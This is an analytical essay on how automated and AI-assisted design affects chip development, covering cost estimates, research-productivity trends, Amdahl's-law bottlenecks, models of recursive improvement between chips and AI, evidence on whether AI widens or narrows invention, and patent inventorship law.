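Automated design has cut some jobs, such as shaping the metal of a radio amplifier, from months to days. Whether technology as a whole improves faster depends on how much of the total time those jobs took and on what engineers do with the time they save. The chip industry began trying to measure this in the 1990s.

### The design productivity gap

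For most of the history of chips, the number of transistors a factory could fit on a chip grew faster than the number an engineer could design in a year. The industry calls this the design productivity gap. A widely copied chart from SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, put the growth in transistors per chip at 58% a year and in transistors designed per engineer at 21%. After ten years at those rates, a chip has about 97 times as many transistors but an engineer designs only about 7 times as many, so the design team must be about 14 times as large.

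The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a joint forecast by chip companies, their suppliers and universities. Its chapter *2001 Design* (2001) estimates that a low-power chip for a hand-held organizer cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design technology since 1993. In this model, that 23-fold difference means the advances raised an engineer's output by about 48% a year for eight years. Transistor counts that double every two years grow 16-fold in that time, so on these figures the tools improved slightly faster than chips grew.

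The roadmap's figure doesn't fit with SEMATECH's, since growth of 21% a year comes to less than fivefold over eight years. Reuse may explain part of the difference, because the roadmap's model treats the reuse of blocks from earlier chips as an advance in design technology, so a team gets credit for gates it copied.

The $342 million is also hypothetical, because nobody designed the 2001 chip with 1993 methods. A company facing such a bill would have built a simpler chip, or none. According to ITRS (2003), the cost of design determines whether a company should put its special features into a new chip or into software running on a standard one. The tools therefore probably saved less than $327 million per chip, and much of their benefit was that companies could afford to design chips they would otherwise have gone without.

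The people who wrote the design chapters had a reason to value design tools highly, and in 2001 they complained that the industry invested far more in manufacturing processes than in design technology. But they had a good case that design had become the larger cost. In 2003 they put the one-off costs of manufacturing a new chip, mainly the masks that print its patterns, at about $1 million, compared with the $15 million design cost in the 2001 example. They called the cost of design the greatest threat to continuing the roadmap. The estimates remained a regular part of the roadmap, and *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) still has an appendix on the cost and value of design technology.

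### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the effort behind Moore's law in a different way. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Chip density doubled roughly every two years for decades, which is growth of about 35% a year. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, research productivity would have been constant. Nobody has counted the people who work on Moore's law, so the economists estimated their number by dividing the main chip companies' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. By this measure, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to achieve the same doubling.

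With research effort in the early 1970s set at 1, research productivity fell from 35/1 to 35/18, or about 1.9. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the yearly decline as 6.8%, which halves productivity about every ten years. It also describes each researcher as 18 times less effective at "generating economic value", but the figure measures only the percentage growth in density per researcher.

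A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling will therefore add 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, each will add about 1.8 million times as many transistors as a researcher did in the 1970s, so it seems strange to say that researchers have become less productive.

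The reply is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but doubling chip density every two years still requires a growing research effort, whatever the ratio is called. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries and products, and Nintil, a blog that reviews research on technological progress, points to a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States.

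The spending figures include chip companies' research on new products as well as on denser transistors, a weakness that matters more for design tools. An engineer who lays out a phone processor counts as a researcher, although the layout does nothing for Moore's law. Research effort aimed at density alone may therefore have grown less than 18-fold.

Research productivity fell during the same decades in which Verilog, logic synthesis and automatic placement spread through the industry. This rules out the strongest claim for automated design, that it made chip research as a whole more productive year after year. It doesn't show that the tools were useless, because we don't know what would have happened without them. The industry might have needed 50 times as many researchers, or Moore's law might have slowed earlier. The roadmap's $342 million was an attempt to estimate this for one chip.

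### How much time a faster design stage saves

Suppose a company takes 36 months to bring out a new chip, with 24 spent on design and 12 on everything else. If software makes design ten times faster, design takes 2.4 months and the whole cycle takes 14.4, which is 2.5 times faster. Even if design took no time, the other 12 months would remain, so the cycle would be only three times faster.

The general formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than people expect. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

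1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 24/36, or two thirds. The vendors' claims of recent years cover most of the range:

| Speed-up of design | Design stage | Whole cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 36 months | 1× |
| 4× | 6 months | 18 months | 2× |
| 10× | 2.4 months | 14.4 months | 2.5× |
| 50× | 0.5 months | 12.5 months | 2.9× |
| Instant | 0 | 12 months | 3× |

Going from a 10-fold to a 50-fold speed-up in design saves two more months. Once design is ten times faster, the company would do better to shorten the remaining year of work, since halving it saves six months.

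The 2001 roadmap gave manufacturing time in weeks and design time in months or years. But manufacturing is only part of the work that follows design. In Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Brendan Burke lists testing the first chips, raising the share of working chips the factory produces, building them into systems and refining the software. Some of this work can overlap with design. For example, programmers can start on the software before the chip exists if they have a good simulation of it.

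Errors lengthen the cycle further, and nearly all the chip projects in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey needed a second version. If a second version adds four months, the original cycle becomes 40 months and the cycle with tenfold faster design becomes 18.4, so the gain drops from 2.5 times to 2.2. A tool that designs faster but makes more mistakes could easily lose the time it saved. A tool that only prevented the second version would save four months even if it made no stage faster.

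Reported schedules are consistent with moderate gains. Burke writes that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for an advanced AI chip, while Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months as typical for a custom chip designed from scratch. OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño would make that stage 2 to 2.7 times faster. If every chip needs another 12 months after tape-out, the whole cycle shrinks from 30 to 36 months to 21, making it 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. Samples of Jalapeño were already running in June 2026, and OpenAI planned to begin using the chip at the end of the year, so at least six months would separate the first working chips from their first use.

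AI is only one possible cause of even this gain. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Burke also cites a decade of work on packaging, the technology that joins a processor to its memory, and expects that losing any one of these advantages would gradually move the schedule back toward the industry's norm. Burke gives the most concrete account of how AI helped. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, described engineers starting "hundreds" of agents that run verification, timing and area optimizations overnight, read the logs and adjust the tools' settings. That would shorten a stage in which engineers spend much of their time waiting for one run to finish before choosing the next.

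### Chips that help to design chips

The bottleneck arithmetic assumes that the tools improve once, but the tools run on chips, so better chips can improve the tools, which can help design the next chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this loop as an example of feedback in earlier technologies. Koza's group needed 1,000 processors to evolve its patented controllers, and those processors were designed with software. AI has added a second route to the loop, since chips now run the language models that edit circuits for the next generation of chips.

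A growth model gives the condition under which such a loop speeds up. Let A be the quality of chips and R the research effort:

growth rate of A = c · R · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the scale, and β measures how much harder each improvement becomes as A rises. For steady growth, R must rise fast enough to offset A^(−β). In the Moore's law figures, density grew about 35% a year while research effort had to grow about 6.8% a year, so β = 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore took about 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as much research effort as the one before.

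Suppose better chips add to the research effort, so that R grows in proportion to A^k. The growth rate becomes c · A^(k−β). If k is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential, and if k is smaller, progress slows unless companies also hire more people. With β = 0.2, growth speeds up if each doubling of chip quality raises the effective research effort by more than about 15%.

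That threshold looks low. If AI did all the research and twice the computing power meant twice as many AI researchers, k would be 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a similar test, the usual one for AI software, in which the loop explodes if quality has historically grown faster than research inputs. Chip density passes that test easily, with growth of 35% against 6.8% for research inputs.

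Yet better chips have been powering better design tools since the 1970s, and Moore's law shows no lasting acceleration. One reason is that the figure of 0.2 already includes the help researchers got from better computers throughout the period. A new speed-up would need AI to add more than 15% per doubling on top of the help from ordinary computers. The other reason is that computing power can't do all of chip research. Someone has to print and measure test wafers, and more processors don't move wafers through the factory faster.

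Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this second problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* in 2017. Ord places their paper among the models of AI that improves itself. The paper treats research and production as sets of tasks, more of which machines take over with time. If machines can do every task needed to produce ideas, growth can become explosive. If some essential tasks stay slow and nothing can substitute for them, those tasks eventually limit growth, however fast the rest become. Amdahl's law describes the same limit for a single project, where the slow part is the 12 months after design.

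Economists disagree mainly about how quickly the slow tasks would shrink. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field of research speeds up others and higher output pays for more research. If doubling the quality of AI software speeds up research enough to produce 0.8 of a further doubling, the gains shrink each round (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on) and add up to five doublings. If the better software also leads to better chips, and those add another 0.3 each round, the figure becomes 1.1 and the gains grow each round without limit, even though neither software nor chips could sustain this growth alone.

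In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields produces infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This follows from Amdahl's law. The gain can't exceed threefold when machines do two thirds of the work, but the limit rises to tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The result assumes that automation keeps spreading, which is much more plausible for writing code than for running a chip factory. The researchers call their simulation simple, and the six-year figure is better read as a sign of how sensitive growth is to that assumption than as a forecast.

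The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most of these models let quality rise continuously, but a chip improves nothing until someone has manufactured it and switched it on. Ord therefore counts turns of the loop and calls the time each one takes its generation time. If quality starts at 2 and squares itself at every turn, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, which is extremely fast, but it stays finite after any number of turns. In a comparable continuous model, where quality A grows at a rate of A² per unit of time, it reaches infinity at a definite date.

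A design loop can complete infinitely many turns by some date only if the turns get shorter fast enough. If the first turn takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the turns together take no more than 48 months. If every turn also includes a fixed 12 months for manufacturing and testing, ten turns take at least ten years. Chips could still improve enormously in that time, since the fixed delay limits the number of turns and not the size of each improvement. A loop involving only software wouldn't have the manufacturing delay.

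### What the AI companies report

No company has published a measurement of the whole loop in which AI helps design chips and better chips speed up AI research. Google has used AI to lay out parts of several generations of its TPUs and to redesign some of their arithmetic circuits, but it hasn't reported how much this sped up the chips' development or improved them. The available evidence is about AI research in general, which depends on chips for its experiments.

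In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more computing power and organizational investment.

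A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, meaning that AI systems help design, train and debug their successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports this remark alongside figures from the October report. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

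Both statements can be true. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and AI could have helped it release each one sooner without changing how fast the best model's abilities grew. Writing code is one stage of AI research, as layout is one stage of chip design. I would still give more weight to the October report, which is based on a measured index, than to an interview in which a chief executive describes the company's products.

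The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports its study of the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on data about the company's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI's help alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold.

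The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, which would put AI's contribution nearer 1.3. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

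Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same study as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. For software this is a serious possibility. The study is weaker evidence about chips, because Anthropic buys its computing power from other companies, and a delay at a chip factory would show up in a study inside the company only when the company ran short of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists a shortage of computing power for experiments among the things that may slow software progress.

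### Which kind of disruption the data support

Most of this evidence concerns faster progress along an existing curve. If the doubled pace at Anthropic lasts, it would be a higher growth rate r in the S-curve formula. For chips, the clearest gain is a shorter time to tape-out, which doesn't necessarily raise r.

Suppose one company needs 24 months to design a chip and another needs 9, and both have to choose a manufacturing process at the start. If they launch on the same day, the faster company's process is 15 months newer. If density doubles every two years, its chip is about 1.5 times as dense. A year later, both companies' chips have improved by the same percentage, so the faster company's chip is still 1.5 times as dense. Its lead stays constant because the factories set the pace at which density grows. Faster design would speed up improvement only if engineers learned something from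 each chip that they needed for the next, so that a shorter cycle meant faster learning. That seems more likely for the architecture of AI chips, which is still changing quickly, than for the size of transistors.

There is little evidence that automated design raises the ceiling. PrefixRL's 64-bit adders took 12% to 20% less area over the middle of their range. If a whole chip shrank by 20%, a factory could fit 1.25 times as many circuits into the same space, equal to about eight months of Moore's law at its usual pace. But the gain would come only once, and adders fill only a small part of a chip. The figures on schedules, costs and research effort can't show whether automated design has started a new curve, because they measure how fast companies produce a kind of device that already exists.

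Burke suggests testing whether AI has changed the pace of chip design by seeing if OpenAI's second chip reaches tape-out in less time than its first, Jalapeño, which took nine months. If the second takes longer, Jalapeño's speed may have been due more to Broadcom's existing technology and the simplicity of a first design made for one kind of work than to AI.

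## Does automated design change what kinds of things get invented?

Design software might help companies make the same products sooner, or lead them to products engineers would not have thought of. Which is more likely depends partly on how invention works. Some researchers describe invention as combining existing parts, while others describe it as a search through possible designs, in which changing one part alters the value of the rest.

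### Combining parts that already exist

The economist Brian Arthur argued that new technologies combine older ones and in turn become parts of later ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who said he got the idea of an electric lighting network by combining the light bulb with the pipes that already supplied homes with gas.

In 2006 Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea on simulated circuits. Their program started with a NAND gate, wired existing circuits together at random, and kept any result that met an item on a list of needs, such as an AND gate or a one-bit adder. Each circuit it kept became a part for later attempts. The program eventually built an 8-bit adder, but it could reach complicated circuits only if the list also included simpler, intermediate ones.

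Lee Fleming studied combinations in US patents, using later citations as a sign of usefulness. According to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary of the 2001 study, inventors who tried unfamiliar parts or combinations produced less useful inventions on average, but their results varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

A design program can try far more combinations than a person can, which can make unfamiliar designs worth trying. Suppose familiar designs score 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and unfamiliar ones score 8 with a standard deviation of 5. An engineer who can build only one design would do better on average with a familiar one. But the best of 100 random tries is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives about 15 for familiar designs and 20.5 for unfamiliar ones. This advantage depends on tests that are accurate enough to pick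 out the good designs.

### Getting stuck on a rugged landscape

The NK model represents invention as a search. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) traces the model to evolutionary biology, where Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin used it in 1987, and credits Daniel Levinthal with bringing it into management research ten years later. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a design is a string of N choices, each 0 or 1. Each choice contributes a value that depends on its own setting and those of K other choices, and the design's fitness is the average of these contributions.

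Suppose a radio has three parts, so N = 3, and each part comes in an old version and a new one. The power supply's contribution depends on which amplifier it feeds, the amplifier's on the antenna, and the antenna's on the power supply, so K = 1. All three parts follow the same table:

| This part | The part it depends on | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 |
| Old | New | 0.3 |
| New | Old | 0.2 |
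| New | New | 0.9 |

With three old parts, the radio's fitness is 0.6. Suppose an engineer replaces only the amplifier. The new amplifier contributes 0.2 because the antenna is old, the power supply's contribution drops to 0.3 because the amplifier is new, and the antenna's stays at 0.6. The radio's fitness is the average of the three, so it falls to 0.37. Replacing either of the other parts alone has the same effect. With two new parts the fitness is 0.47, and with three it is 0.9.

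An engineer who changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave the old design, although the best design is three changes away. If K were 0, and each part contributed 0.6 when old and 0.9 when new, the same engineer would raise the average contribution from 0.6 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9.

A local peak is a design that no single change can improve. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) examines a landscape with N = 16 and K = 5, where 296 of the 65,536 designs are peaks and only one of those is the best design. If every choice affects every other, a design's fitness is independent of its neighbours' fitness. Each design then has a 1 in 17 chance of beating its 16 neighbours, so there are about 3,900 peaks on average.

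More interaction between parts doesn't always make better designs possible. In large systems where every part affects every other, the peaks are hardly better than random designs, a result Kauffman called the complexity catastrophe. This happens because fitness is an average of N contributions, and an average of many unrelated numbers is rarely far from the middle. Fleming and Olav Sorenson found signs of the same problem in patent citations to inventions that combined highly interdependent technologies.

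### Why a program can find what separate teams miss

If three teams each design a different part of the radio, each can test its new part with the other teams' old ones and correctly report that it makes the radio worse. The company then keeps the old radio, even if the three new parts together would make a better one.

Automated searches can escape a local optimum. USC's pixel-flipping program changes several pixels at once, so it could replace all three parts together. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse design. At a temperature of 0.1, it would accept the drop in score from 0.6 to 0.37 about 10% of the time. Replacing a second part would then improve the design, although restoring the old part would improve it more.

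The strangest-looking automated designs, such as the ST5 antenna and the pixelated radio chips, came from problems in which the parts interact strongly. Engineers who start such a problem from a familiar shape and adjust it search only near one local optimum.

The model doesn't show that a much better peak exists in any real case. The ST5 antenna's results are better evidence of such a peak than the small number of cells in Thompson's tone circuit.

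### What engineers give up without modules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School explained the value of modules in their 2000 book *Design Rules*. A main example was IBM's System/360 family of computers, whose parts connected in standard ways, so people could improve one part without redesigning the rest.

Their argument depends on mixing and matching parts. Suppose a system has four parts, and the quality of each attempt at a part varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A company makes ten versions of every part. If the parts work in any combination, it picks the best of ten for each one. The best of ten is typically 1.54 above average, so the total gain is 4 × 1.54, or about 6.2. If each part works only with the others from the same attempt, the company must choose among ten whole systems. Their quality has a standard deviation of 2, so the gain is only about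 3.1. Modules therefore double the gain for the same amount of work. In general, splitting a system into m modules multiplies the gain by √m.

An integrated design therefore has to be good enough to make up for this loss. Modules have drawbacks too, since someone must decide in advance how they connect, and those rules may exclude the best design.

Integrated designs are also harder to repair. Suppose the radio with three new parts needs a replacement antenna, and only the old version is available. The fitness falls from 0.9 to 0.47. The antenna's own contribution falls by 0.6, but the amplifier's falls by 0.7, so a technician who measured each part would probably blame the amplifier, even though it is not faulty. In what Simon called a nearly decomposable system, most of the loss would show up in the antenna.

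Integrated designs also leave later inventors less to reuse. If invention works by combining parts, an integrated design adds only one part to the stock, where a modular design would add several. Miller's evolved multipliers, for example, did not provide a block for building larger ones.

These drawbacks are small if the integrated design is itself a module with clear connections to the rest of the system. An engineer can put a pixelated power combiner into an ordinary amplifier, or one of PrefixRL's irregular adders into an ordinary processor, and later replace it with anything that meets the same specification. Nearly all the automated designs that have reached products are modules of this kind, so automation has so far mainly changed what is inside modules. Engineers still do most of the work of dividing a chip into modules.

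### Does AI widen the search or narrow it?

The largest studies of what people explore with AI concern science and patents, not circuits or antennas. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. They used another model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

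Individual scientists who used AI, however, published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, and compare these researchers to climbers crowding one popular mountain, which corresponds to a single peak in the NK model.

The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers, and AI papers were under 1% of the total, so science as a whole did not shrink by that much. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

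Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied more than a million individual papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Scientists who applied existing AI tools mostly made unusual combinations of earlier work, while those who adapted AI to their own problem were more likely to introduce new terms. The two studies are compatible, because each paper in a crowded area can still combine ideas in an unusual way.

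Both studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, allows a better test, because biologists gained access to a huge number of predictions almost overnight in July 2021. Three studies from 2026 used this event and reached different conclusions:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
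|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Research on proteins with and without a known structure before AlphaFold2 | Basic research on proteins without one rose 15–40% relative to the others |
| Sun and colleagues | The share of laboratory projects on new kinds of protein, over time | A fall of 1.2 points a year stopped after 2021 |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well and badly | Repeat studies rose 64%, but first studies of unsolved proteins did not rise |

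Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied biologists who use structures and found no similar increase in early drug research. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, and Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, used the same public archive to study laboratories that determine structures by experiment, so their disagreement is more puzzling.

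The studies' results probably differ partly because they use different comparisons. Sun and colleagues estimate that by late 2024 the share of new proteins was 4.4 percentage points higher than the old trend predicted, which assumes that the decline would have continued. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, so they would miss an increase that affected all proteins equally. They also report that experiments on well-predicted proteins rose 41% in total. Hill and Stein find that the overall rate of experiments barely changed, so some of that increase may be work that moved from other proteins.

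Sun and colleagues offer a useful way to predict whether a tool will shift researchers toward familiar or unfamiliar problems. For each kind of problem, they compare the chance of success with the tool to the chance without it. Suppose a tool raises the chance from 60% to 66% on a familiar protein and from 5% to 15% on an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar project is now three times as likely to succeed and the familiar one only 1.1 times, so researchers have more reason to try unfamiliar proteins. A tool that raised the familiar chance to 90% and left the other at 5% would give them more reason to choose familiar ones.

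A simulator based on Maxwell's equations should work about as well on an odd shape as on a spiral, so a search that uses one can explore unfamiliar shapes. Such searches have produced bent antennas and random-looking pixel patterns. A program that learns from existing designs, however, is most reliable on similar ones. Saha and colleagues trained theirs on six familiar types of layout, and it produced familiar shapes.

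Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, studied 2,600 US companies and 791,040 patents filed from 2011 to 2021. They used records of when each company installed AI products to compare companies that had adopted AI with those that had not yet done so. After adoption, companies' patents drew on a wider range of fields, but more of them built on the company's own earlier technology. The companies seem to have applied ideas from distant fields to products they already made. The data end before language models became widespread.

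Language models may have a different effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that generative AI led programmers to use combinations of software libraries that were new to them, and some that were new to everyone. But in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), raters gave people's product ideas an average novelty score of 40.6%, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this small gap is weak evidence about current models.

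Competition could also push companies towards safer projects. In a mathematical model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps rivals, so each invention is profitable for less time before a better one replaces it. As AI does more of the research, companies first try bolder combinations. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of it, the shorter period of profit outweighs the easier search and companies return to small improvements. The model assumes that bold projects need a long period of profit to be worthwhile, which seems more realistic for a new kind of chip than for a better adder.

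### Who counts as the inventor?

Stephen Thaler challenged patent law's assumption that inventors are people by applying for patents on two inventions and naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, upheld the rejection of the applications because American law requires an inventor to be a human being.

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result. Thaler had argued that the owner of a machine should also own its inventions. The court rejected this because an invention is not a physical object whose ownership can pass in that way. It left open whether the law ought to allow patents on advances that machines make by themselves. It also did not need to decide whether a person who uses AI as a tool could be an inventor, because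 Thaler had denied being one.

The US Patent and Trademark Office addresses that more common case in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced its 2024 guidance. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same test to every invention. The inventor must have had "a specific, settled idea" of how to solve the problem, so having a goal or a plan for research is not enough.

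This test is awkward for automated design because a fitness function closely resembles a goal. At USC, for example, nobody had a power combiner's pattern in mind before the search produced it. The engineer could more easily claim to have conceived the search method, or a design made by changing the program's result by hand. The 2005 patent on the controllers that Koza's group evolved names only people as inventors.

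The law firm Sterne Kessler argues in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* that AI is comparable to laboratory equipment when it only checks an idea, but not when it supplies the missing structure. Respondents to a pilot survey in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) drew a similar distinction. They generally thought that prompting a generative AI was not enough to make someone an inventor, but that using AI simulation tools to improve an existing technology was.

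Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which a company lost its patents because it had left out an inventor and could not find that person to correct the error. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news article from 商傳媒, reports a law firm's warning that a single claim without a human inventor might likewise invalidate a whole patent. The article adds that the USPTO's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and that judges have not yet ruled on its approach. The firm advises companies to keep the detailed instructions they gave the AI as evidence of what a person contributed.

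The economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse thinks these arguments miss the main problem. In *Patents after the Invention Machine* (2026), he argues that AI matters most because it makes candidate inventions very cheap to produce. If so, a patent office could receive far more applications than it can examine, whoever the inventors are.

### Writing the specification and judging the result

Engineers who use these programs spend less time choosing shapes and more time deciding what the design must do. NASA's team, for example, rewrote the fitness function for the ST5 satellites' new orbit.

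A specification given to a design program has to include things that nobody needs to tell an engineer, such as the maximum thickness of a lens. Writing a complete one therefore depends on knowing what usually goes wrong, which engineers have mostly learned by doing the detailed work themselves. Engineers also have to review the program's designs, and this review is the main bottleneck for Verkor's chip-design agents.

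The evidence on how teams change is indirect and inconsistent. Acharya and colleagues found that companies adopting AI built larger inventor teams with more varied skills and hired more first-time inventors. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers in science had smaller teams, mainly because they had fewer junior researchers (an average of 2.0 instead of 2.9, compared with 3.6 instead of 4.0 for senior researchers). If chip design follows the pattern in science, companies will have fewer junior engineers doing the detailed work that teaches people to write a good specification.
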